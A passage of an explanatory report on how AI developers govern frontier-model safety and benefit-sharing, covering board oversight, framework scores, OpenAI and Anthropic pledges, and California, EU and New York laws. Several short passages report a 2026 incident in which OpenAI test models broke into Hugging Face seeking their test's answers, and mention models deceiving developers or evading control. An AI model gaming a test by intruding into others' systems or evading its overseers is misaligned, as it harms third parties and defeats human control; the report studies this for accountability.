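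Alphabet's board opposed the proposal. It replied that all the directors oversee AI and regularly discuss AI strategy, and that the existing committees can take up particular risks as they arise. This answer is reasonable for strategy, because AI now affects almost everything Google does, but weaker for safety. The full board includes Pichai, the chief executive, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, while only independent directors can sit on the Audit Committee. A committee of independent directors could question Pichai's judgement about a launch without him in the room.

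The proposal won 3.73% of the vote. Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of the voting power, so it could not have passed if both opposed it. But their votes alone don't explain the size of the defeat, because even if both opposed it and everyone else voted, only about 8% of the other votes supported it. At the same meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote, which would end the founders' control, won 31.1%. Many investors evidently want Page and Brin to have less power but don't think a new line in a committee charter is worth pushing for.

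The founders' control also limits the independent directors, who can investigate whatever they like but keep their seats only as long as Page and Brin are willing to re-elect them.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft states who is responsible more clearly than Google does. It delegates the management of AI risks to designated senior executives, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for this, the highest score among the twelve companies they studied. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, although its framework doesn't make this officer's duties clear. Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical and retests its models at least every six months.

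Microsoft's framework gives its board a small role, but the shareholders who wrote the proposal at Alphabet cited Microsoft as a company that had already made a board committee responsible for AI. Microsoft's directors have therefore been told to oversee AI, though not to approve models.

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before their release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard the test used an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4. The company later acknowledged that it had, and that the board hadn't approved the test.

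The test was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it was small and GPT-4 was far weaker than today's models. The worst reported result was that Bing behaved strangely towards some users. But oversight worked badly. The Deployment Safety Board had the right to review a model before release, yet a product team could give the public access without defying the board, simply by not asking for a review. Perhaps the team didn't ask because it considered the launch an experiment and not a release.

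According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing to stop the wider rollout after it learned of the test. OpenAI's own directors reportedly heard about the breach from an employee rather than from Sam Altman, which is unlikely to have helped them trust what he told them.

A technical control would have worked better than a rule. If Microsoft's servers had blocked all public access to a new model until someone on the board entered an approval, the team would have had to ask. None of the five companies in this section has published a commitment to such a control.

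### Meta and Amazon

Meta makes one of the firmer promises among the five companies. If a model reaches Meta's critical threshold, the company would limit access to a small number of experts while it tries to reduce the risk. If it can't, its 2025 framework commits it to "stop development".

A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes that Meta describes, so the promise is narrower than it looks. If a rival's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, Meta's model wouldn't be unique, and Meta could continue. Stelling and colleagues point out that this measures danger relative to what is already available, rather than by how much harm the model could do.

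A leadership team at Meta makes the judgement, with advice from outside experts "where relevant". Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts, not models. The company's directors are in a weak position to overrule Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

At Amazon, if a model exceeds a critical threshold, the team that tested it must report this to the senior vice president whose team is developing the model, the chief security officer and a lawyer. This list is sensible, since the senior vice president has an obvious interest in the launch and the other two mostly don't. But the framework doesn't appear to give either of those two, or the board, a veto.

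Outsiders cannot find out who at Amazon could refuse to launch a model, but the company is much more exact about computer security. It spends nearly three pages of its framework on security, including the encryption standards it uses, and got the highest score of any company for its measures against theft.

METR found in December 2025 that all five companies' frameworks set conditions for halting a release, but only those of Google, Microsoft and Meta also set conditions for halting development. Conditions for halting development matter more since the 2026 attack by OpenAI models that were still in testing.

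### xAI

xAI's arrangements are the least clear of the five. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model, and zero for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. It did better than most at describing the harm it wants to prevent. It set a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It was the only company to publish a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

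xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such results. A draft of its framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 scored above them in hacking tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August.

xAI may have had a good technical reason for removing the thresholds, since a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company that deletes a limit just after exceeding it should explain why, and nobody at xAI was responsible for demanding an explanation. An independent committee with the power to approve amendments would at least have had to take responsibility for the change.

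xAI's legal duties have weakened as well. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up this status by May 2024, shortly after Musk had first sued OpenAI. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI.

When xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation, its directors mainly lost a protection, because the old status would have let them openly delay a profitable model for the public's sake. That status would rarely have forced the company to be careful.

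SpaceX's acquisition of xAI probably matters more. The directors with ultimate authority over Grok now sit on SpaceX's board and also oversee its rocket and satellite businesses. Musk runs and controls SpaceX, so in practice he probably makes the decisions at xAI, whatever is written in its framework.

### Developers that name nobody

Several leading developers have published no framework, so they have not named who decides. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the most important Chinese developers, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Others, such as China's Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI, signed but published nothing. These developers may well have people who review their models, but outsiders don't know who they are or whether they can stop anything. The gap is more serious than at a company that only sells access to its models. Alibaba,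 DeepSeek and Mistral let anyone download the weights of many of their models, and a decision to release weights can't be reversed.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these documents. They scored every company on 65 criteria, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance.

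Google's published total of 20% is close to 20.5%, the average of its scores on the four parts (22%, 21%, 27% and 12%). Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. Of the five companies in this section, Meta scored 21%, Google 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%.

All five companies scored poorly on governance: Microsoft got 25%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google 12%. Only Magic and Cohere, both much smaller companies, scored lower than Google.

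These scores are low, but the standard is demanding because the criteria come from industries such as nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their procedures. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best provision any of them had written for each governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. For the whole study, the equivalent figures are 54% and 18%. The low governance scores are therefore harder to excuse, because companies could improve more in governance than in any other area by copying provisions that others have already written.

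The scores for oversight show both how the method works and where it can mislead. Two criteria cover this subject. One asks whether a committee of the board oversees AI risks, and the other asks whether any additional body does so. OpenAI scored 90% on the first for its Safety and Security Committee and 0% on the second. If the two count equally, its score for oversight is:

(90% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 45%

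Naver gets the same result from the same two scores. Anthropic scored 25% for its board, which had no dedicated risk committee in the framework, and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, for an average of 50%. Google scored 10% for other bodies and at most 10% for a board committee, so its average is at most 10%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI scored zero for other bodies and at most 10% for a board committee, so each averages at most 5%.

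The differences between the top and the bottom are informative, but the order at the top is not, because averaging raises a company's score for having two bodies even if neither is strong. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI, although only OpenAI has a committee with an explicit right to halt a release. (Stelling and colleagues read the April 2025 text, which gave the committee less power than it has now.) OpenAI could raise its score from 45% to more than 80% by creating a second body and describing it as well as Anthropic describes its trust, even if that body never did anything.

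The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall and second on governance, with 38%. It may have deserved these rankings, since it promises yearly external audits and has a dedicated management committee for AI risks. But a company will find it easier to meet the researchers' criteria if their organization helped write its framework.

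The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes a broader comparison called the AI Safety Index. It uses 33 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. It also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, such as safety research and model cards. This can change the companies' ranking. The index puts Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework has more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

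The rankings measure different things. Meta wrote a slightly better document, and Google does more safety work that outsiders can see. The document matters more for determining who can stop a release, because good research doesn't give anyone the power to block one.

Still, both comparisons depend largely on what companies publish, so they can give a company too little credit or too much. Google gets no credit in the twelve-framework study for its Launch Review forum, which the company says approves models, because Google describes it in a different document. Microsoft gets almost no credit for its board's oversight of AI, for the same reason. But a grader working only from documents in 2022 would have given Microsoft credit for a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before public use, without knowing about the test in India.

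## Promises to share the benefits of AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body that can, at least in principle, overrule the chief executive on safety. Both companies have also promised to share AI's benefits with humanity. This promise is easier to check than their safety commitments because much of it involves money, but very few people inside either company could enforce payment.

### OpenAI's profit cap

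When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples.

TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invested $10 million, whose returns would be capped at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing from it.

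A limit of 100 times the original investment seems very high, and some people doubted from the start that it would make OpenAI different from any other AI start-up. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees, in which case nearly all of the value would have gone to the nonprofit.

OpenAI also wrote the cap into its contracts with investors, and the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company, could enforce it. Only directors with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees, which gave those directors binding power over how OpenAI shared its profits.

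The cap's weakness was that OpenAI could renegotiate it. According to the online explainer *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 200 times after four years and 600 times after ten.

There is no sign that OpenAI's nonprofit ever received any money through the profit cap. The nonprofit shrank after 2019. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

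### What the nonprofit got in exchange

OpenAI dropped its profit cap in its October 2025 restructuring. Sam Altman had argued that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Investors were also pressing OpenAI to loosen the nonprofit's control. Those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly demand $26.6 billion back, plus interest, if it didn't do so by certain deadlines.

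The law requires a charity's assets to serve its charitable purpose, so the nonprofit couldn't give its claim away. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* asked whether a stake of about $37.5 billion, the figure in early reports, would be fair payment. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price rises far enough. Part of the increase probably came from OpenAI's rising value rather than harder bargaining.

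Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that all the caps together had allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion. (The real total isn't public.) Ignoring the extra shares and any dilution, the nonprofit's income would compare as follows:

| Total profits paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
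|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $0 | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, its nonprofit will do much better with an equity stake than it would have with the cap on investors' profits. The cap would have been better if OpenAI became far more profitable than any company has been, which is the case it was designed for. The nonprofit's right to extra shares makes up some of the difference. That right was worth about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

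Not For Private Gain takes roughly this view. It describes the loss of the cap as regrettable, because the cap would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, but accepts that the nonprofit can start spending sooner. A charity that has money now, rather than a claim on distant profits, can fund research on bioweapon defences this year. If the dangerous period is close, that money may be worth a lot more than money that arrives later.

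The change also removed an enforcer, because investors' returns no longer have a limit and no one has to vote on whether they have reached it.

### Half of one per cent

The Foundation's stake had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026. In March it had promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year, which is

$1 billion ÷ $200 billion = 0.5%

American private foundations must generally give away about 5% of their investment assets each year or pay an excise tax on the shortfall. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be $10 billion. The rule doesn't apply to it because it is not a private foundation under tax law, even though it has more assets than the Gates Foundation.

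The $1 billion is still far more than the nonprofit granted in 2024 ($7.6 million) or 2025 (about $41 million). The grantmaking also seems to be ahead of schedule. ITHome reported in early December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

The Foundation's larger promise, of $25 billion for health and for protecting society from AI's risks, has no deadline. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfil it. Not For Private Gain reasonably finds this pace surprising, given how soon the Foundation's leaders expect AGI.

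The Foundation has some reasonable excuses. It made its first full-time hires only in March, and spending billions well requires staff. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, said of the new AI fortunes that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is also in OpenAI shares, which are harder to sell while the company is private, though a public offering would remove most of that difficulty. The Foundation could sell some of them without losing control of the company, because its power to appoint OpenAI's directors comes from a separate class of stock.

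Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus too much on the money. He thinks whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is equally important. A free chatbot that gives good medical advice to 100 million people might do more than any grant. But every popular product benefits its users, so by this standard OpenAI could claim to be keeping its promise just by growing.

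### Who decides what the Foundation spends

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides how the Foundation spends its money. Bret Taylor, its chair, announced the spending plan and its leaders, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker from the funder Coefficient Giving, runs the work on life sciences. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the work on AI resilience, which includes model safety and defences against biological threats. Anna Makanju, formerly an OpenAI vice president, runs the work on AI for civil society and philanthropy.

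In 2025, an advisory commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended that OpenAI give the nonprofit much more money and consult communities widely about grants. OpenAI provided the money, but the commission was temporary and its advice was not binding.

The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) notes that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. A grant from the Foundation can help the public while also saving the company an expense or improving its reputation, and directors who serve both organisations may not examine closely which purpose was the main one.

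Not For Private Gain describes two cases in which the Foundation may bear costs that would otherwise fall on OpenAI or its other investors. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their memberships from company funds, so the Foundation may have paid a bill that OpenAI would otherwise have paid. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity, but has not made clear whether its own contribution could come from the Foundation's shares. If the whole contribution came from those shares, the Foundation would lose nearly a fifth of its holding, while OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing.

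The attorneys general of California and Delaware could act if the Foundation misused its assets, and they would have a strong case if it gave its shares to people with ties to the company. But they would have a very weak case if it only spent slowly. None of the restructuring commitments that Not For Private Gain lists sets a minimum for grants or a deadline for the $25 billion.

### The Windfall Clause

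A company could instead promise to give away a predetermined share of its profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign such a promise while enormous profits are still unlikely. The obligation would work like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The bands would depend on the size of the world economy, so that inflation or ordinary growth wouldn't trigger the obligation.

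Here is their illustrative schedule, with dollar amounts that assume world output of about $120 trillion a year:

| Profits as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of this band to give away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

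OpenAI would owe nothing today. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and it expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Even if all of that revenue were profit, it would be below the first threshold.

If a developer one day made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion in the second band and 20% of the $800 billion in the third:

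$10.8 billion + $160 billion = $170.8 billion

That is about 8.5% of its profits. If OpenAI paid out all its profits, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would entitle it to more than the clause would require until profits reached about $16 trillion a year. OpenAI's current arrangement is therefore more generous than the Windfall Clause in any future most people would consider plausible. However, a signatory of the clause would have to hand the money over for public purposes, whereas the Foundation can keep its shares for decades.

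O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might agree because the promise would cost them little at first. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. After discounting for the delay and the low odds, they estimated the expected cost of signing at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the most generous American company donated in cash in 2015.

"The Windfall Clause" argues that companies could legally sign such a commitment. Courts judge a corporate gift by what directors knew when they made it, so a small expected cost is easy to justify to shareholders. The paper compares the commitment to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked reasonable then and later earned him more than $5 billion before tax.

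Both arguments have become weaker since 2019. With a 10% chance of the same windfall, the expected cost would be about $6.5 billion, and it would be higher still if the profits might arrive in 2035 rather than 2060. The best time for companies to sign was therefore when they didn't expect to have to pay. A public benefit corporation would have an easier legal case than an ordinary company, but it would still have to persuade its investors.

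Some people would prefer governments to tax the windfall and let voters decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall, but argue that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money could go to people in other countries, as tax revenue seldom does. A person in Malawi who loses work to an American model gains little from a higher American corporate tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for similar reasons.

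O'Keefe and colleagues worried more about evasion. A company could move profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or use accounting tricks to stay just under a threshold. They hoped careful drafting would prevent much of this, but left monitoring and enforcement for later work. They also didn't decide who would distribute the money, saying only that the distributors should be effective, accountable, acceptable to developers and seen by the public as legitimate.

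No major developer appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's former profit cap came closest, since it was also a contract whose obligations grew with the company's success.

### Anthropic's duties and its founders' promises

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. This purpose doesn't oblige the directors to give anything away. A director could sincerely believe that Anthropic benefits humanity by selling a useful model at a high price and reinvesting the profit.

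Anthropic made its most specific promise about money in October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's share offering. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value reached $2.25 trillion, the Fund could hold 7%, or about $158 billion.

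Anthropic has committed the first 5%, but each further 2% is "at the board's discretion", so the directors could decide against it without breaking a commitment. Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed the baseline or the Fund's governance when it made the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that the Fund could give in different ways, including direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. A charity can find it awkward to send money to people who aren't poor. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. But an owner normally controls its subsidiary, and state officials have less say over a company's subsidiary than over a charity. Unless Anthropic writes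 in some protection, a future board that needed cash might be able to change the Fund's plans. By contrast, OpenAI can't take back the OpenAI Foundation's shares, though the foundation spends slowly.

Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL valued at $112 billion at the offering price. Their promise is therefore worth more than the company's, but it is personal, so neither Anthropic's board nor the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can make a founder donate. Each founder can presumably choose the causes and the timing.

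Reuters, in the Straits Times report, put the total at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, counting the Fund, the founders' pledge and the company's matching of employees' stock gifts. The Fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the founders' pledge for about 7.5, so most of the total depends on what individuals do with their own wealth. The matching scheme is partly a company promise, but Anthropic contributes only after an employee gives, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

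The history of such pledges isn't very encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate most of one's wealth, in 2012. His foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025 from assets of about $16 billion, according to *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. More than three quarters of the money went to another nonprofit that Musk had founded, which runs schools in Texas. The $400 million is about 2.5% of the foundation's assets. That doesn't prove the foundation broke the rule requiring it to give away 5% a year, because foundations can make up a shortfall the following year. Anthropic's founders may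 well do better, because they made their promise in public and in detail, and Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan were already discussing which charities do the most good as doctoral students.

### Whether anyone has a mandate over benefits

No body at either company has powers over benefits like those of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) over safety.

| Promise | Who decides | Who could enforce it |
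|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 to 2025 | Nonprofit directors with no financial stake | The same directors, and state attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | The Foundation's board | State attorneys general, but with no deadline to enforce |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board decides on extra shares; control of grants not announced in October | Unclear |
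| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Each founder | Apparently nobody |

OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. On other matters, such as setting prices, choosing which countries get a product or deciding how much to spend on free access, they can also weigh shareholders' profits, like the directors of any public benefit corporation. The Foundation could replace them if it thought they were neglecting the public, but it has no committee responsible for checking whether they are.

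The LTBT comes closer, because its purpose covers the long-term benefit of humanity and not only safety. When Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the trust "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". If the trustees thought the company was keeping too much of its gains, they could elect directors who would put more shares into the Fund. They have no known right to approve the Fund's grants or to demand a minimum payout.

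Weaker oversight is easier to excuse for promises about benefits than for promises about safety, because a foundation that gives too little this year can give more next year, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has downloaded them. But some decisions about benefits are also hard to reverse. OpenAI's nonprofit can't realistically get the profit cap back, and Anthropic will find it much easier to give outsiders a say over the Fund now than after the Fund has $100 billion and a staff used to deciding for themselves.

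## Laws that require internal oversight

AI companies made their safety promises voluntarily, but governments have begun to enforce some of them. California makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will enforce a very similar law from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice specifies which people inside a company should oversee the risks. None of the three requires a company to have a body that can halt a launch, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

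| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | EU rules since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty on internal governance | Describe the company's practices and follow them | Assign four responsibilities and give each enough resources | Describe the company's practices "in detail" and follow them |
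| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Include recalling a model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

### California enforces what companies write

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates, and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

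The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

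The text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house, how it manages the risks of that in-house use, and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

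SB 53 lets each company choose its own oversight practices. Larch, the invented company that launched a model without telling its directors' committee, probably would not have broken the law, because nothing in its framework required anyone to notify the committee. If the framework had promised the committee ten days' notice, launching without that notice would have been a violation. SB 53 therefore makes a good oversight mandate legally binding once a company adopts it, but doesn't require the company to adopt one.

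Some duties apply whatever the framework contains. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from in-house use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They must also share staff reports of serious dangers with directors at least once a quarter. They can materially change the framework without anyone's permission, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

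Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of in-house use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier draft, described by the California State Assembly, would have required, starting in 2030, yearly outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety rules. The final law only requires companies to describe how they approach outside assessment.

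### Two early tests of SB 53

California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as High. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't seem to have put them in place.

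OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). It said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. This defence is awkward, because a company that explains an unclear rule on launch day can choose the reading that permits the launch. But it may well succeed legally, since a court would find it hard to punish a company for breaking a rule with two reasonable meanings.

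The Hugging Face attack in July fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The rules did not cover it because most of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these.

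The attack fits better under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But KQED reported that the models broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test, and OpenAI could argue that they stole from another company rather than deceived its own staff. I think a law about AI companies losing control of their models should clearly cover this attack. California's November lawsuit over the attack relies on older laws instead.

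### Europe says who should do what

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by showing in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

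The code is much more specific than SB 53 about internal oversight. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise to assign four responsibilities. They can count on having done this properly if they follow the arrangement below, as appropriate to their risks:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to the executives who run research or products.
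- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the whole system is adequate.

The board must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team can't test a large model properly if the product team is using all the chips.

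This arrangement would have helped at Larch, where reviewers worked for a research head with a stake in the launch. At Anthropic, the chief science officer has served as Responsible Scaling Officer. If he also runs research, he wouldn't fit the monitoring role, though Anthropic may have given that role to someone else.

Signatories also promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Each company decides this itself, but it must explain to the EU's AI Office how it reached its decision. It must also give the office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and why any breaches occurred.

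The public sees much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A signatory could therefore publish a phrase as vague as Google's "appropriate governance function" and tell only the AI Office exactly who makes the decisions. That is still better than telling nobody outside the company.

The code would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI linked the attack to its model on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July, assuming the code applies to a research prototype.

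The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have publicly penalised any developer under them yet. It needs staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and urged the Commission to pay far more than usual to recruit them.

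### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments addressed her complaint by aligning the act with California's law.

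The two laws now use nearly the same definitions and require a framework to cover the same ten subjects. Under New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York might use this wording to reject a framework with only a sentence or two on governance, but a company could argue that the difference is trivial.

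New York has a clearer advantage in administration. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and large developers will fund the office. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after a serious incident. Developers must tell the office who owns large stakes in them and name three people to answer its inquiries.

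New York also shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, starting when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. But it copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a company might not have to report a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

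A different company in the OpenAI group is responsible for complying with each law. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, must comply with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, must comply with the code, and its board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes".

It makes legal sense for the Irish company's board to answer for models that the Irish company provides. But OpenAI doesn't say who sits on this board, how the board learns about a model or whether it can refuse one. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, and the Irish directors presumably depend on colleagues in San Francisco for test results. If they can keep a model out of Europe, that power could be a valuable check, because OpenAI would be embarrassed to explain why a model was safe enough for Americans but not for Europeans.

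Under this framework, OpenAI promises to present "material updates" to the SSC and to the Irish board "for oversight". It doesn't promise to wait for their approval, or even to present the changes before they take effect. OpenAI's legal department runs the update process and determines which changes are necessary. This process is still slightly better than the one for the Preparedness Framework, whose amendments OpenAI doesn't have to show the SSC.

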